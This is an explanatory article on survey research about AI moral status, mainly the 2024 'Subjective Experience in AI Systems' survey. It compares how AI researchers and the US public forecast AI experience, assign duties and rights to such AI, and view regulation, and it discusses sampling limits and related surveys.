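Jaime Banks and Nicholas Bowman's Perceived Moral Patiency scale, published in 2023, measures how much people think a robot deserves moral consideration. It has 18 statements, three each on care, fairness, authority, loyalty, purity and liberty. They include "This robot should be treated as an equal" and one saying that the robot should be obeyed. The HRI Scale Database rates the scale at 92%, taking off only one point because Banks and Bowman did not report the loadings of all items.

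Banks and Bowman's patiency scale refers to "this robot", so it is better suited to experiments. Researchers can show people different robots and see whether a more human-like one gets more consideration, which helps show whether attitudes depend on the person or the machine. Mays, Cummings and Katz ask about robots in general, so their scale is more useful for comparing people or learning what laws they would accept. It also covers duties, which the patiency scale leaves out. Banks had already published a separate scale of perceived moral agency in 2019.

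The Moral Concern for Robot Scale, which has a 2025 version, grew out of a two-page conference paper by Nomura, Kanda and Yamada in 2019. Like the patiency scale, it measures concern for robots, not what robots owe people. To find out whether the same person would deny robots rights but still give them duties, researchers can use Mays, Cummings and Katz's scale alone, or would have to combine two of the others. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the paper on the 2024 survey that asked AI researchers and the public about rights and duties, cites both Mays, Cummings and Katz's scale and Banks and Bowman's.

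## What AI researchers and the public believe about AI sentience

In the 2024 survey of AI researchers and the US public, Mays and her co-authors asked people to suppose that an AI system had subjective experience, and then to say what rights and duties it should have. Without that supposition, someone might reject a statement like "Robots should be allowed to vote" only because they assume that robots feel nothing. The survey also asked when an AI system with subjective experience might exist.

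### The May 2024 survey

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* has nine authors. Jeff Sebo of New York University proposed the study, and Noemi Dreksler managed it. The paper's list of contributions credits Mays and four co-authors with designing the survey, and the philosopher David Chalmers helped with the design. The list also credits Mays with writing and editing the paper.

The team recruited members of the public through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, using quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The final sample was 825 US adults, after the team excluded 12 people who failed an attention check and one who left before reaching it. To find AI researchers, they emailed a random selection of people who had published in 2022 at leading machine learning venues, such as the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The invitation reached 9,407 people,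 of whom 582 (6.2%) took part.

The survey team defined subjective experience as the ability to experience the world "from a single point ...", and gave perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain as examples. This is broader than sentience, because a system that saw colours but never felt good or bad would have subjective experience without being sentient. Respondents could see the definition again by moving the cursor over the term.

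### Forecasts

Some respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist in 2024, 2034 and 2100. Others gave the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Everyone then gave the chance that no such system would ever exist. The table shows the median answers.

| Question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such an AI existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
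| Chance for 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance for 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when it is 10% likely | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when it is 50% likely | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when it is 90% likely | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The typical AI researcher and the typical member of the public both thought it very unlikely that AI had subjective experience in 2024, but more likely than not that it would by 2100. Opinions varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI researchers put the chance for 2100 at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 95% or more. The groups' forecasts differed significantly only on the chance that AI would never have subjective experience, which averaged 29% among AI researchers and 37% among the public.

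In the second format, people who think AI can never have experiences could not say so, and still had to enter a year by which such AI would be 90% likely. The team excluded years of 9999 or later, which some people may have entered to mean "never".

To compare the formats, the team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers. Among AI researchers, the median probability for 2100 was 71% in the first format and 90% in the second. Among the public, it was 70% and 97%. For 2034, the first format gave the higher median among AI researchers, at 30% compared with 12% in the second. The team reports no significant difference between formats, but it tested only the year in which each person's curve reached 50%, and the median curves cross at about 2050. The 2050 figure is therefore less sensitive to the format than the figures for 2034 or 2100. People with no firm view may also choose 2050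 because it is a round number.

People also misjudged what others believe. In the first format, AI researchers guessed that the typical AI researcher would say 50% for 2034, twice the real median.

### Recognising experience in an AI

AI researchers and the public both gave a median estimate of 60% for the chance that humans could tell if an AI had subjective experience. About three-quarters of each group considered the views of technical AI researchers, and those of neuroscientists and psychologists, very or extremely important in deciding this. Forty-eight percent of the public said the same of the AI's statements about itself, compared with 34% of AI researchers. Such statements are weak evidence, because a chatbot learns from human writing about inner lives, and its developer can train it to claim or deny having one.

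Respondents also said how confident they would need to be that an AI has subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median was 65% for AI researchers and 67% for the public. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* presents this as a sign that people do not demand certainty, but these thresholds are still high. Sebo has argued elsewhere that it would be irresponsible to ignore even a small chance, unless it is negligible. Most respondents required much more confidence than that, although a quarter of each group set a threshold of about 40% or lower.

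### Duties and rights for an AI that has experiences

The team then asked people to assume they were confident that an AI had subjective experience. The table shows how many somewhat or strongly agreed with each statement about how the AI should behave or how others should treat it.

| The AI should... | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| have a responsibility to treat all other beings well | 81% | 85% |
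| be accountable for its actions | 74% | 77% |
| have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 57% | 48% |
| receive care and protection, as pets do | 48% | 55% |
| have "computing rights", such as updates and energy | 35% | 49% |
| have some civil and political rights | 29% | 36% |
| have autonomy, free from others' control | 29% | 33% |

Both groups also thought such an AI should behave with integrity, honesty and fairness. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average was 0.96 for AI researchers and 1.27 for the public. On these questions, the groups differed significantly only over computing rights.

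The items on integrity and on treating others well closely resemble the responsibilities factor in Mays, Cummings and Katz's scale. The item on treating other beings well shares the scale's opening phrase, "have a responsibility to", while the item on integrity uses "be expected to". *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* cites the scale for a similar pattern of results, including support for duties such as acting fairly and respecting others. Neither the paper nor its supplement describes any items as borrowed.

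More importantly, the scale covers robots in general, whereas respondents to the 2024 survey had to imagine an AI that has experiences. They still put duties well ahead of rights, so the preference can't come only from a belief that machines feel nothing. It may partly reflect how easy the duties are to accept. Hardly anyone wants a dishonest AI, whatever it feels, but giving it a vote would require people to give something up.

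Support for protecting AI systems was higher if they had subjective experience. Only 12% of AI researchers and 22% of the public thought society should protect the welfare of AI systems without subjective experience for the systems' own sake, compared with 46% and 43% for systems with it. Support for protecting systems with subjective experience was about the same as for business corporations (47% and 49%) and far below support for protecting animals (91% in both groups). The definition of subjective experience did not require that the AI suffer, so the lower support for AI than for animals does not necessarily conflict with basing moral consideration purely on the capacity to suffer.

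In an experiment within the survey, the team asked people to imagine working in 2034 at a technology company whose largest AI model may have subjective experience. Some read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, some read that it had none, and some read nothing about safeguards. People who read that there were no safeguards supported the project about one point less, on a five-point scale, than people who read that there were. This suggests that many people care about an AI's suffering when someone brings it up. People who read nothing about safeguards supported the project about as much as those who read that the company had them, and may have assumed that any company would have them.

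AI companies disagree about whether to take AI welfare seriously. As *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* notes, Anthropic has begun to assess the possible welfare of its models, but in 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

### Where AI researchers and the public part

AI researchers and the public disagreed most about whether anyone should build AI with subjective experience and how governments should respond. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never build such AI and 31% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. Of the public, 66% wanted governments to pass regulation immediately, while AI researchers were split, 41% to 40%.

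In both groups, more people opposed an outright government ban than supported one, by 41% to 31% among the public and 66% to 15% among AI researchers. Some people apparently think developers should hold back but governments shouldn't force them to.

Most of the public (85%) and most AI researchers (68%) wanted developers to put safeguards in place now. This is the broadest agreement on policy in the survey, but the statement mentioned only "harms and risks", so some respondents may have been thinking of harm to people and others of harm to the AI. Many were clearly concerned about harm to people, since 59% of the public and 46% of AI researchers thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

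The public and AI researchers also disagreed about which tasks require subjective experience. The team listed 13 tasks and asked whether an AI would need subjective experience to do each as well as a skilled human. For working as a therapist, 68% of the public and 43% of AI researchers said yes. The figures were 61% and 33% for being a fair judge, and 56% and 34% for being an author who captures the complexity of the human condition. No task got a yes from a majority of AI researchers.

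These beliefs could affect how people react as AI improves. Someone who thinks good therapy requires feelings, and then gets good therapy from a chatbot, can conclude either that the chatbot has feelings or that the therapy wasn't really good. AI therapy got the lowest ratings of any task in the 2023 survey by Novozhilova, Mays and colleagues, which suggests that many people start out closer to the second conclusion.

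### Who answered

The main reason to doubt the figures for AI researchers is that 94% of those invited did not take part. A sample of 582 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, but that doesn't cover ways in which the people who declined might differ from those who took part. The invitation said only that the survey was about AI, which lessens this concern because people with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to accept. But 42% of those who gave their academic position were PhD students, and only 18% of the sample worked in industry, so the results are better evidence about academic machine learning than about the people building the most advanced systems.

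The two groups also differ in more than expertise. The AI researchers were 85% men, mostly under 36, and more than half lived outside North America. In the public sample, women were generally more opposed than men to developing AI with subjective experience, so having few women among the AI researchers may explain some of the difference between the groups' views on building it.

Personal traits had little relation to the public's forecasts. But AI researchers who used generative AI more than once a day gave a median of 2043 for the year when AI becomes 50% likely to have subjective experience, compared with 2050 for those who used it about once a month. Using AI may make AI experience seem more plausible, or people who find it plausible may use AI more. The difference could also be due to chance, because the team made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

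The public sample has a different problem. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared 1,510 Americans from Prolific with 1,099 from the polling company Ipsos, whose sample matched the census on more characteristics, including education and income. Both groups took the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the research organisation Sentience Institute, in late 2024. Their answers differed by a statistically significant amount on 82% of the questions. Even small differences can be significant in samples this large, but support for banning the development of sentient AI differed by nine percentage points, at 57% on Prolific and 66% in the Ipsos sample. The share who thought sentient AI already existed was 11% on Prolific and 17% in the Ipsos sample.

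Prolific users were also more educated and more liberal, and 64% of them had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. Weighting the answers would not fix the problem, because the traits that Pauketat and colleagues measured explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI. For several other attitudes, the traits predicted a gap in the opposite direction.

If the May 2024 sample was skewed in the same direction, the survey understated the public's support for a ban, moral concern for AI and sense of danger. The gap between the public and AI researchers on whether to build such systems could then be wider than the survey shows. The size of the error is hard to estimate because the two surveys asked different questions.

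### How much the wording matters

In a later part of the survey, 254 AI researchers answered questions about AI that can experience pain and suffering. A third said it could never exist. The median estimate of the chance that it will exist by 2100 was 40%, well below the 70% that AI researchers gave for AI with subjective experience.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* treats this 30-point drop as a sign that the wording affects the answers, since the main definition also mentioned pain. But part of the drop is to be expected, because any AI that suffers has subjective experience, while an AI could have subjective experience and never suffer. The survey can't show how much of the drop is due to this and how much is a reaction to the word "suffering".

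The public made a similar distinction. Before reading the full definition, 24% said AI would never have subjective experience, but 47% said it would never feel positive or negative states such as pleasure or pain, and 52% said it would never have emotions. Both groups also ranked emotions, one of the capacities they most doubted AI would ever have, among those that contribute most to deserving moral consideration.

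Only about half of each group said that consciousness requires subjective experience, although many philosophers treat the two as the same thing. Survey questions about whether AI is "conscious" or "sentient" may therefore measure several beliefs at once.

### Other surveys on AI sentience

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier rounds of AIMS, in 2023, one in five US adults thought some AI was already sentient, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported banning it. The median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years.

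The AIMS figure for current AI conflicts less with the 2024 survey than it seems to. One in five is the share of AIMS respondents who said yes, whereas 5% is the median probability that respondents gave in the 2024 survey. In an early question in the 2024 survey, 18% of the public and 17% of AI researchers said it was already more likely than not that some AI had subjective experience, which is close to the AIMS result.

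The difference over a ban is harder to explain. Only 31% of the public in the May 2024 survey wanted one. The use of Prolific is not the main reason, because 57% of Prolific users supported a ban when they took AIMS a few months later. AIMS excludes people with no opinion from its percentages, but excluding the 28% of the public in the May survey who were neutral or did not know would raise support only to about 43%. The word "sentient" may account for some of the remaining difference, if it makes people think more readily of suffering machines or of hostile ones in films.

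The question's wording probably also affected the five-year forecast. AIMS respondents guessed "how many years from now" AI will be sentient, which presupposes that it will be. Respondents to the 2024 survey gave the year when AI experience would be 50% likely, and their median answer was about 26 years away.

Colombatto and Fleming's 2024 study of how people attribute consciousness to language models adds to the evidence that the public is unsure. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* summarises their results and those of AIMS as showing that a sizable share of people either don't know whether current systems have subjective experience or think they might have some. Many more people accept that possibility than believe current systems have subjective experience. In May 2024, at least half of the public put the chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed at 5% or more,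 though most of them would presumably have said no if asked whether one existed.

Specialists have given broadly similar answers to those of AI researchers. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 82% rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, but only 27% said the same of future systems. In 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, whose median estimate of the chance of "digital minds" was 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. These estimates may be high because some respondents study digital minds for a living, and people who thought the idea absurd would be unlikely to choose that work.

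None of these surveys shows what the public would think after studying the question. Many people have given little thought to whether AI can have experiences, and their answers could easily change. Mays and her co-authors call for studies in which people engage more deeply with the science and ethics, and a public assembly like the one in Syracuse would be one way to do this.
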